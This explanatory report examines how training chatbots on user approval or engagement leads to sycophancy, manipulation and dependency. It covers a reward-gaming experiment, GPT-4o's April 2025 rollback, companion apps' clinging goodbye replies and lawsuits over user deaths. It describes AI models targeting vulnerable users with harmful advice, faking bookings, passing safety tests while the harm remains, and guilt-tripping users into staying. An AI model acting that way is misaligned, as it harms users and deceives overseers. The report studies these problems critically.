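Williams and colleagues also gave the trained chatbots two established tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
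| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users scored slightly better than the original. One reason is that the test questions don't come with notes about a gullible user, so they don't trigger the harmful behaviour. Targeting can't be the whole explanation, however, because the chatbot trained entirely on gullible users did only moderately worse than the original on two tests and no worse on the third. Presumably this is because encouraging a relapse is quite different from accepting a wrong answer in a quiz.

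Adding safety data produced the best scores on two of the three tests, but the harmful replies in therapy conversations remained. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked. Checking conversations like those used in training would be more informative, but usually only the developer has them.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help much either. The blog post reports that when trained chatbots wrote out their reasoning before replying, they almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and only occasionally described it as exploiting a weakness. One chatbot read that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and recommended it on the grounds that the doctors were wrong. The training had rewarded only the replies, not the written reasoning.

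### How realistic was the experiment?

Williams and colleagues built exploitable feedback into the experiment. Gameable users consistently rewarded support for harmful urges, the booking tool always failed, and people who took risks in the advice setting always enjoyed them. The researchers acknowledge these limitations and say that only experiments in real use could establish how often such behaviour occurs. Their results are good evidence that training can discover and exploit a weakness of this kind, but they don't measure how many people have one.

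The simulated ratings came mostly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model that the researchers were training. It may have had quirks that no human user shares. It also rated every conversation on a ten-point scale, whereas real users rarely rate anything and don't always explain why. A lower-stakes user study by Wen and colleagues, which the paper cites, partly makes up for the lack of real people. It found that training on human feedback could teach models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

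An eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 is also far less capable than current chatbots. A stronger model could probably identify vulnerable users from subtler cues, but its safety training might be harder to undo. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and caused no more harm than training on one or two steps. Their experiment therefore doesn't show a chatbot learning to build a relationship over weeks in order to exploit it.

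Companies also rarely make approval the only reward. When Meta added hearts to its rewards for helpfulness and safety, the main problems were needless goodbyes and less helpful replies, which are much milder than encouraging a relapse. Even a mixed reward can go wrong, as it did with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

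OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple calculation shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point less than a frank one on the main signal, but 2 points more on each of two new signals. If one new signal has a weight of 0.2 and the main signal 0.8, flattery changes the total by

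(0.2 × 2) − (0.8 × 1) = −0.4,

so training discourages it. Adding the second signal at the same weight reduces the main signal's weight to 0.6, and the total becomes

(0.4 × 2) − (0.6 × 1) = +0.2.

Training now encourages flattery, though neither signal would have been enough without the other.

OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone. They were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' doubts, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

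Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and block future releases over problems with behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests looked good.

GPT-4o's sycophancy is the best-documented case of approval training going wrong in a major product, but it is not a clean experiment because several things changed at once. OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change would help if users grew tired of flattery, but could make the problem worse if flattery made them more attached.

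### Return visits and the choice of version

In its account, OpenAI says that its A/B tests include "usage patterns" but doesn't say which ones mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team behind it. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

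Engineers had created many candidates for the April update and picked a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, a version called HH internally stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise users, but the company released it anyway.

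Both the training reward and the choice among versions, which depended partly on return visits, may therefore have favoured sycophancy. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested return visits as a check on misleading engagement, but the check failed here because the flattering version did better on both ratings and return visits. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure to the reporters, saying people return when ChatGPT is useful to them. HH may well have been more useful in other ways, so the test doesn't show how much of the increase came from flattery.

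OpenAI described the version it rolled back to as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known as GG, was also sycophantic. They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less. Some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that some of GPT-4o's remaining users protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. For these users at least, the preference for an agreeable chatbot lasted, so a longer test would not have corrected for it.

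### From thumbs-up to donations and watch time

The targeting that Williams and colleagues found would carry over most easily to companion apps, which talk to each user privately and may remember personal details. Using revenue as the reward could make it worse. With thumbs-up, the 2 per cent of users who were gameable each counted no more than anyone else. If they paid ten times as much as other users, they would account for about 17 per cent of the income, and therefore of the reward.

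An AI streamer has less room to treat people differently. It can address a donor by name and tailor the reply to influence them, but everyone else hears it too. It can still deceive viewers, who may pay towards a new microphone that it will never buy, just as the simulated users approved of bookings that didn't exist. In both cases, the model is rewarded before anyone can check its claim.

Rewarding watch time instead of thumbs-up would change what a chatbot learns in the booking setting. A false confirmation earns a thumbs-up but ends the conversation, so a reward for length would favour the other tactic, raising doubts and asking what else the user might enjoy. It would also discourage the chatbot from ending conversations, unlike the reward for hearts that led Meta's chatbot to say goodbye too readily.

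Rewarding approval produces flattery less reliably in AI entertainers than in AI assistants. A user who asks for advice often wants reassurance, but viewers who come for surprises may pay a streamer to insult them. An AI streamer trained on donations would then learn to insult its viewers, and a test for excessive agreement would not detect the problem.

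## Dependency on AI companions

Users can become dependent on an AI companion whether or not it flatters them or pleads with them to stay, and neither behavior always causes dependency.

### What counts as dependency

Dependency, as defined earlier, means that a person has difficulty cutting back and that their use harms or displaces other parts of their life. Someone who enjoys a nightly chat but happily skips it to see friends meets neither condition. A habit, such as opening the app on the bus, can be automatic but harmless. Useful reliance, such as on reading glasses, may be very hard to give up, but it supports the rest of a person's life.

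Attachment can be hard to tell apart from dependency. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, turning to the other for comfort, and drawing enough security from the bond to pursue other activities. He argues that users of AI companions show all four, though he considers the evidence for the last tentative. Most people are attached to their families in this way, so grief at losing an AI companion doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

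Doctors have no agreed diagnosis for dependency on chatbots. The nearest equivalent is gaming disorder in the International Classification of Diseases, which requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued play despite bad consequences, typically over 12 months. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that critics question whether chatbot addiction is a valid concept, because few studies have documented damage to people's daily lives.

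A housebound woman might talk to a companion for four hours a day and feel better for it. Four hours is a lot, but it satisfies neither part of the definition. It would matter more whether she could go an evening without the companion, and whether the conversations have replaced phone calls to her sister or filled empty afternoons. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active users, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness, but it did find an indirect one through problematic use.

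A second user deletes the app every Sunday and reinstalls it by Tuesday. He clearly finds it hard to cut back. If he is also losing sleep or missing work, he is dependent, even if he uses the app for only 40 minutes a day.

The third case is a viewer who donates his rent money to an AI streamer. He is dependent if he repeatedly resolves to stop and then donates again, but a single donation, though harmful, isn't dependency. He would look the same as a rich fan in the streamer's donation log. The case is hypothetical because the studies below cover chatbots rather than donations, and their results may not apply to a performer with thousands of viewers.

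### When users say goodbye

A companion could make it harder for people to cut back by making each conversation harder to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, about 12 to 23 per cent contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations.

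They then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then wrote that it was leaving. They collected 200 replies to this last message from each app, and two researchers classified the replies.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
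| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the average to 31 per cent. The abstract also refers to "real farewells", although only the companions' side of the conversations came from real use of the apps. Each conversation began afresh, so the audit shows only how the apps respond to new users, not to people who have confided in them for a year.

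The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. This is a broad definition of manipulation, since a friend might say the same. But even without this category, about a quarter of the replies from the five commercial apps would still be manipulative. Some of these implied that the companion would suffer if the user left, and others described the companion grabbing the user by the arm.

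The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Participants then sent a farewell, received one of six scripted replies, and could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

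| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaining of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

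All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. Promising one more thing worked best, and it did not make people significantly more inclined to quit. A company that tracked session length and cancellations would see no drawback to it. Restraint and neediness did make people more inclined to quit, which the company would probably notice.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing". In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, that reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change how much people expected to enjoy the rest of the conversation. With all the tactics, angrier users sent more messages but did not stay longer, which suggests that they wrote a quick retort and left. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely,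 even when the chatbot had just role-played grabbing their arm.

This is good evidence that a companion's reply can delay someone's departure, but not that people become dependent, because the delay averaged at most about a minute and a half and was measured after a single session. The tactic also worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to rely on a relationship. Participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, and people with a real reason to leave might be less curious.

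### Companions that need looking after

Some people in long relationships with AI companions describe companions that seek reassurance or make it hard to leave. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI systems, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One participant decided to delete her companion after her exams, but its farewell made her reconsider. Another spent her mornings assuring a companion that she loved it, because it kept asking whether she meant it. When a student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. In the most serious case, a companion threatened suicide when the user tried to break up with it.

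De Freitas says such messages appeal to users' motive to give care, which is separate from their motive to seek it. A user who leaves a companion that seems distressed loses a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need help. He suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially susceptible, as may adolescents.

The goodbye experiment gives this theory little support. "I need you" was the least effective of the five tactics, and guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. But fifteen minutes is probably too short to feel responsible for a chatbot, and De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better on users who are already attached. Nobody has tested that prediction yet. The interviews are consistent with it, but Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and public posts about AI relationships, so we can't tell from their study how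 common such experiences are.

Shen and colleagues searched 14 Reddit communities for people who already considered themselves addicted, and analysed 334 posts and comments. Of the 197 that described symptoms, 55 per cent described preoccupation with the chatbot, 32 per cent conflict with other activities, 23 per cent failed attempts to cut down and 19 per cent distress when they could not use it. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and no longer enjoyed old hobbies. By their own account, some of these people meet both parts of the definition, but the study was likely to find such people because it searched for them.

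The researchers sorted the cases they could classify into three types. The largest, with 125 cases, was escapist role-play, in which people became absorbed in stories and characters. Another 86 involved a chatbot that served as a friend, partner or therapist. The remaining 13 were "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people were drawn in by the pursuit of information and ideas. Recovery also differed by type, and replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed more promising for role-players.

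In all three types, users could get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort, which Shen and colleagues call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. This can happen even if the chatbot never pleads with users to stay and was not rewarded for engagement. A chatbot trained only to follow instructions well could be enough for someone who wants to spend every evening inside a story.

### Relief from loneliness

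Companions also help people. De Freitas summarises experiments he ran with other colleagues, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard was the main reason. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from day to day.

He also describes a six-week study in which university students given a wellness companion app reported better wellbeing than a comparison group without it. They also felt more connected to their university, which is the opposite of withdrawing from other people. In a survey of Replika users, 3 per cent said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Such reports can't establish what would have happened otherwise, but if even some of them are right, the benefit is large.

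Human contact may still work better. In another study that De Freitas cites, daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The comparison somewhat favored the human peers, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have retained earlier conversations.

People have a good reason to return daily when relief arrives within minutes but has to be renewed the next day. The housebound woman may have few alternatives, so daily use could be sensible for her. For someone who would otherwise have called a friend, the same relief could remove the discomfort that would have prompted the call. Loneliness could fall on average even if both of these things happen.

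### What four weeks of use does

In a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal).

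The trial measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. On a separate scale, it measured problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences, which is closer to dependency as defined here. After the first week, scores averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, near the bottom of both scales.

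People with the expressive voice chose to talk for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. At the same level of daily use, their final scores were lower by 0.11 for dependence, 0.04 for problematic use and 0.03 for loneliness. A more engaging design does not necessarily make people more dependent. But these estimates hold daily use constant, and the voice itself increased daily use, so they exclude any harm from the extra minutes.

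Conversation topics had similarly small effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones (by 0.03) but less emotionally dependent (by 0.06). The lower dependence does not fit the simple view that confiding in a chatbot leads to dependence on it.

Heavier users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people, which is the result that best fits the popular worry. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy use. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps, but some people may have turned to the chatbot because their lives got worse in the second week. The trial's pre-registered questions, set out in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concerned voice and topic, not time spent.

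Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly in all groups over the four weeks. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the season or the holidays.

Kirk and colleagues designed their British trial to look for a gap between liking a chatbot and wanting more of it. In addiction research, such a gap is a warning sign, because people can go on craving something they enjoy less and less. Across all versions of the chatbot, sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. Both changes were steeper with the relationship-seeking versions.

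The relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the lift shrank over the month. After four weeks, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between users of the two kinds of chatbot, with a margin of error of 0.05. Social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, also too little to distinguish from zero. The relationship-seeking chatbots made people more interested in future AI companionship without measurably improving or harming their emotional or social health.

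The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those assigned to discuss politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people from a separate study who had used the chatbot only once. Relative to them, only the people who discussed politics had improved, which suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

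The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it had risen or fallen. In 23 per cent, sadness had risen while liking had fallen, which the researchers describe as a signal that dependency is forming. Both trends are noisy, so some people would show this pattern by chance, and the difference between people given different chatbots is more informative than the 23 per cent. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional topics, there was one more for every 11.

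Even these people were not necessarily dependent, because nobody tested whether they could have stopped. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often a little sad when something ends. Still, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had used it once.

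### How current systems respond

The trials used chatbots that researchers had configured. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) instead tested eight general-purpose models that consumers could use for free in April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a recently widowed retiree and a student living alone, in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. In most conversations, the simulated user gradually treated the chatbot as a person, declared an attachment, handed over decisions to it, or did all three. A language model then scored each of the chatbot's replies from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the user), with 1 as neutral.

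Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok. GPT-5 scored 0.40, and two Gemini models scored about 0.8. When the user escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models, all but the two Claude models, became significantly more encouraging than in ordinary conversations. In one conversation about decisions, Grok 4.1 agreed that the user should come to it first and added that it was available at any hour.

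The main judge was also Claude Sonnet 4, so it may have favoured related models. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order, but the ratio between the highest and lowest scores fell from 7.1 to 2.4, and 10 of the 24 main comparisons differed in whether they were statistically significant. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps. Singh and colleagues tested no dedicated companion apps, and their simulated users always acted first, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a chatbot becomes clingy unprompted.

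The data in *When Chatbots Accommodate* include 145 conversations donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and 386 conversations from 110 participants who talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 to 30 percentage points more likely than either companion app to give practical advice. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its transcripts mix many different characters.

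Over the four weeks, the likelihood that GPT-4.1 would answer inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere, but rarely challenged what they said. The paper treats the loss of questions as a concern, since a good question can help someone think a problem through instead of brooding on it. Chen and Hiniker, by contrast, list constant follow-up questions among the ways companions coax people into staying. Both readings are plausible, so counting questions isn't enough to tell whether a companion encourages dependency. Researchers would also need to know whether people felt free to stop answering.

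### Did training on engagement cause this?

The goodbye experiments provide strong evidence that some companion behaviour prolongs use. This behaviour plausibly harms people, but that is less certain. Some users report serious harm, and lawsuits over deaths allege worse, but the trials found small average effects, some harmful and some beneficial. The evidence that training on engagement produced the behaviour is indirect.

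Training on engagement creates an incentive to keep users talking when they try to leave. Chai Research selected replies using labels that depended on whether the user kept writing. Under those labels, the neutral goodbye in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues would usually have been a failure, and the "one more thing" hook would often have been a success. Training on single replies would favour the hook because it brings extra messages immediately, but not the clinging reply in the earlier example of the attached viewer, which lost income at first.

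Yet Chai, the one app in the audit whose developer is known to have selected replies this way, had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five commercial apps. The audit was done about two years after Chai's paper and did not establish how the app was choosing replies by then. Five apps are also too few to show a pattern. Still, anyone who cites the audit as evidence that engagement training causes clinging has to explain Chai's lower rate.

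Prompts could produce the same behaviour. The companion that threatened suicide was playing a character that a user had created, based on a mentally ill character from a book. Its instructions may have called for possessiveness, and a model following them would act possessively. In a clearer example, the researchers scripted only Jessie's first reply to the goodbye, but in at least one conversation it went on pleading, asking "Don't I matter to you at all?" Jessie ran on a general-purpose model that the researchers had instructed to talk like a companion app but had not trained to prolong conversations.

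Imitation may explain why models needed so little instruction. Human writing has many lovers who beg each other to stay and friends who prolong a goodbye, so a model asked to play a devoted girlfriend has plenty of examples to follow.

Some of the behaviour is probably deliberate. Shen and colleagues quote Character.AI's warning to people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". This was a standard notice on a settings screen, so no model had to learn it. A company can also write neediness into a companion's personality because it expects customers to like it. Flourish's score of zero shows that a companion app can avoid the problem, but Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose and business, and perhaps in its training, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

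Behaviour can also change without training. GPT-4.1's drift away from questions happened during four weeks of conversations with the same users, and its memory of earlier sessions is a more likely explanation than a change in its weights. The method used in that audit, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the reward that would best explain a system's replies. It can't recover the reward the developer used, and according to the paper, its estimates support claims about how systems respond, "not why".

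Broader comparisons leave the same gap. Singh and colleagues found that models from one company behaved more like each other than like other companies' models of similar size, and they infer that the difference comes from training done after the initial learning from text. That later training covers safety, personality and much else besides engagement. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest that developers rely too much on short-term preferences, which would fit their finding that warmth appeals most at first. Developers may also simply have decided to make their chatbots friendlier.

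A company could fairly easily test directly whether training on engagement makes a model more manipulative. It would give the model the same characters and farewells before and after the training, and count the manipulative replies. With 200 replies from each version, a rise from 13.5 to 25 per cent would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but a rise to 20 per cent would not. Such a pair of models was not available for any of the studies described here.

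## Harm to companion-app users, and the lawsuits and laws that followed

Lawsuits could supply the evidence that the studies lack, because a court can order a company to hand over its training records. But so far the public has mostly seen complaints, which give the plaintiff's account, and the defendant usually disputes it.

### The deaths of Character.AI users

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that the company or other users created. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, his mother, Megan Garcia, learned of the relationship only after his death. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, and Google, which had invested heavily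 in it.

ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* summarises Garcia's account of how her son became increasingly unable to sleep or concentrate at school as his obsession with the chatbot deepened. The complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), alleges that AI developers give their systems human qualities to blur the line between fiction and reality. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) added that companies hook children with flattery, long conversations and a detailed memory of what they have disclosed. A company could build all of these features without rewarding engagement in training. Memory, for example, can be ordinary software that adds old messages to the model's input.

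Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, saying she was not prepared to hold that a language model's output is speech, according to the free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Google said it had not helped develop Character.AI's products. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so her claims about the design never went to trial.

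The other families included the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) describes their complaint, one of three filed against the two companies in September 2025. The parents allege that Juliana told a character about her suicidal thoughts and that it kept talking to her without directing her to help.

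There is no public evidence that a reward for engagement produced the replies that either child received.

### What Character.AI measured

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the state's Attorney General alleges that the company's characters put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. The Attorney General also alleges that the company tracks use by age group, including users who say they are under 13, collects session metrics for "product analytics, personalization, and monetization", and creates new characters in response to demand and market trends to attract users and keep them on the app.

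These allegations describe a company that watched engagement closely and considered it when making product decisions. They don't establish that engagement was a training reward. Kentucky also says the company controls its "reinforcement-learning protocols", but reinforcement learning can use any reward. Taobao's avatar, for instance, learned from a judge's scores for accuracy and helpfulness.

Kentucky cites more than 20 million monthly users and more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month. That averages about 100 minutes per user per month, or a little over three minutes a day, so most users were probably not absorbed in the app. But a small group could still have been using it for hours every day, and the lawsuits are about those users.

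In November 2025, Character.AI removed open-ended chat for users under 18. Kentucky says that children can still reach it by entering a false birthdate and that the replacement features include romantic and violent stories.

### Bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company's filings describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits.

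Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures Koebler reported from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million in 2025, while total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8–9 million a month.

These figures suggest that longer conversations were not always good for business. A subscriber pays $9.99 a month however much she chats, and every reply costs the company money, so a very heavy user can be unprofitable. Advertising changes this, because users who chat longer see more advertisements. Adams wrote that the company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Both came after the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta, so neither explains how the characters behaved at the time. A start-up can still want long sessions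 before they are profitable, because growth attracts investors.

Adams also wrote that the company had saved money by training openly available models further instead of building its own. This is some evidence of where its recent models came from, but not of what the further training rewarded.

In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company said it expected to complete a court-supervised sale by the end of November or early December, and would wind the platform down if no bid allowed it to continue. Bot Mutiny reports that a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, and reserved the right to object. The company said its privacy practices had not changed and users could export their data or delete their accounts. Deletion protects users' privacy, but investigators may need some of the users' conversations, so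 a court should order the company to preserve the relevant ones.

### Replika's change of character

The best-known harm involving Replika came from a restriction on erotic role-play, which its developer, Luka, had offered to paying subscribers. In early February 2023, users found their companions deflecting sexual conversation, and some felt that the companions had turned cold in general. On the app's Reddit forum, people described grief and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services. De Freitas and colleagues later found that posts there became more negative after the change.

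Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company had never intended Replika as an erotic product and wanted to make it safe. In late March she restored the earlier behaviour for people who had joined before 1 February.

Around the time of the change, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for failings that included having no age checks and no proper legal basis for using people's data.

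Users' distress is good evidence that many had become attached to their Replika companions, but the immediate cause was Luka's decision to restrict the conversations. Users could vote replies up or down, but Luka has not disclosed how much those votes influenced the early 2023 version. It is therefore unclear from this case whether training on the votes, or on anything else, had made the companions easier to become attached to. Luka partly reversed its decision after users complained, so an audience can also change a system without a reward signal.

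### ChatGPT and the suits by families

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, but some people use it as a companion. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with it. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging the chatbot had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They later added a claim that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about self-harm to keep users engaged. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

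Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, in which it added a training signal from users' ratings, so that update cannot explain his death. Earlier versions may have had similar problems, but showing that would require evidence about how OpenAI trained them.

Other plaintiffs make broader claims about GPT-4o. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over the suicide of Alice Carrier, alleges that OpenAI designed the model to encourage engagement and to flatter users so they would keep talking. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought by a man who survived a crisis, says OpenAI built it "to maximize engagement" and quotes the company's admission that the model had become overly supportive. That admission concerned an update that was live for only a few days, so it is strong evidence about conversations on those days but much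 weaker evidence about GPT-4o's other months in service.

### The suits by states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, accusing it of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety. They allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa's petition relies partly on earlier suits by parents (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*), so the lawsuits outnumber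 the separate incidents.

OpenAI answered that it has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It told Levy that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use it do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity. A low average doesn't rule out dependency in a minority. If one teenager in a hundred spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

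Florida had sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) covers training in more detail than the news reports of the other suits do. It alleges that ChatGPT learns from users' conversations by default, and that its memory draws people "further and further into engagement". Learning from conversations might only mean imitating the language in them, rather than rewarding the model when a conversation continues. According to Florida's own summary of ChatGPT's original training, human trainers provided the feedback.

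There is public evidence that OpenAI once used approval as part of ChatGPT's reward and considered return visits when choosing a version, but none that either practice caused the deaths in these lawsuits.

### Why incidents cannot settle the training question

An incident can show that a chatbot can give a dangerous reply, but not how often that happens or why. A letter from attorneys general, which the Iowa Attorney General has posted, lists deaths linked to chatbots among people aged 14 to 83. Such a list can't show how many people had similar conversations and were unharmed or helped.

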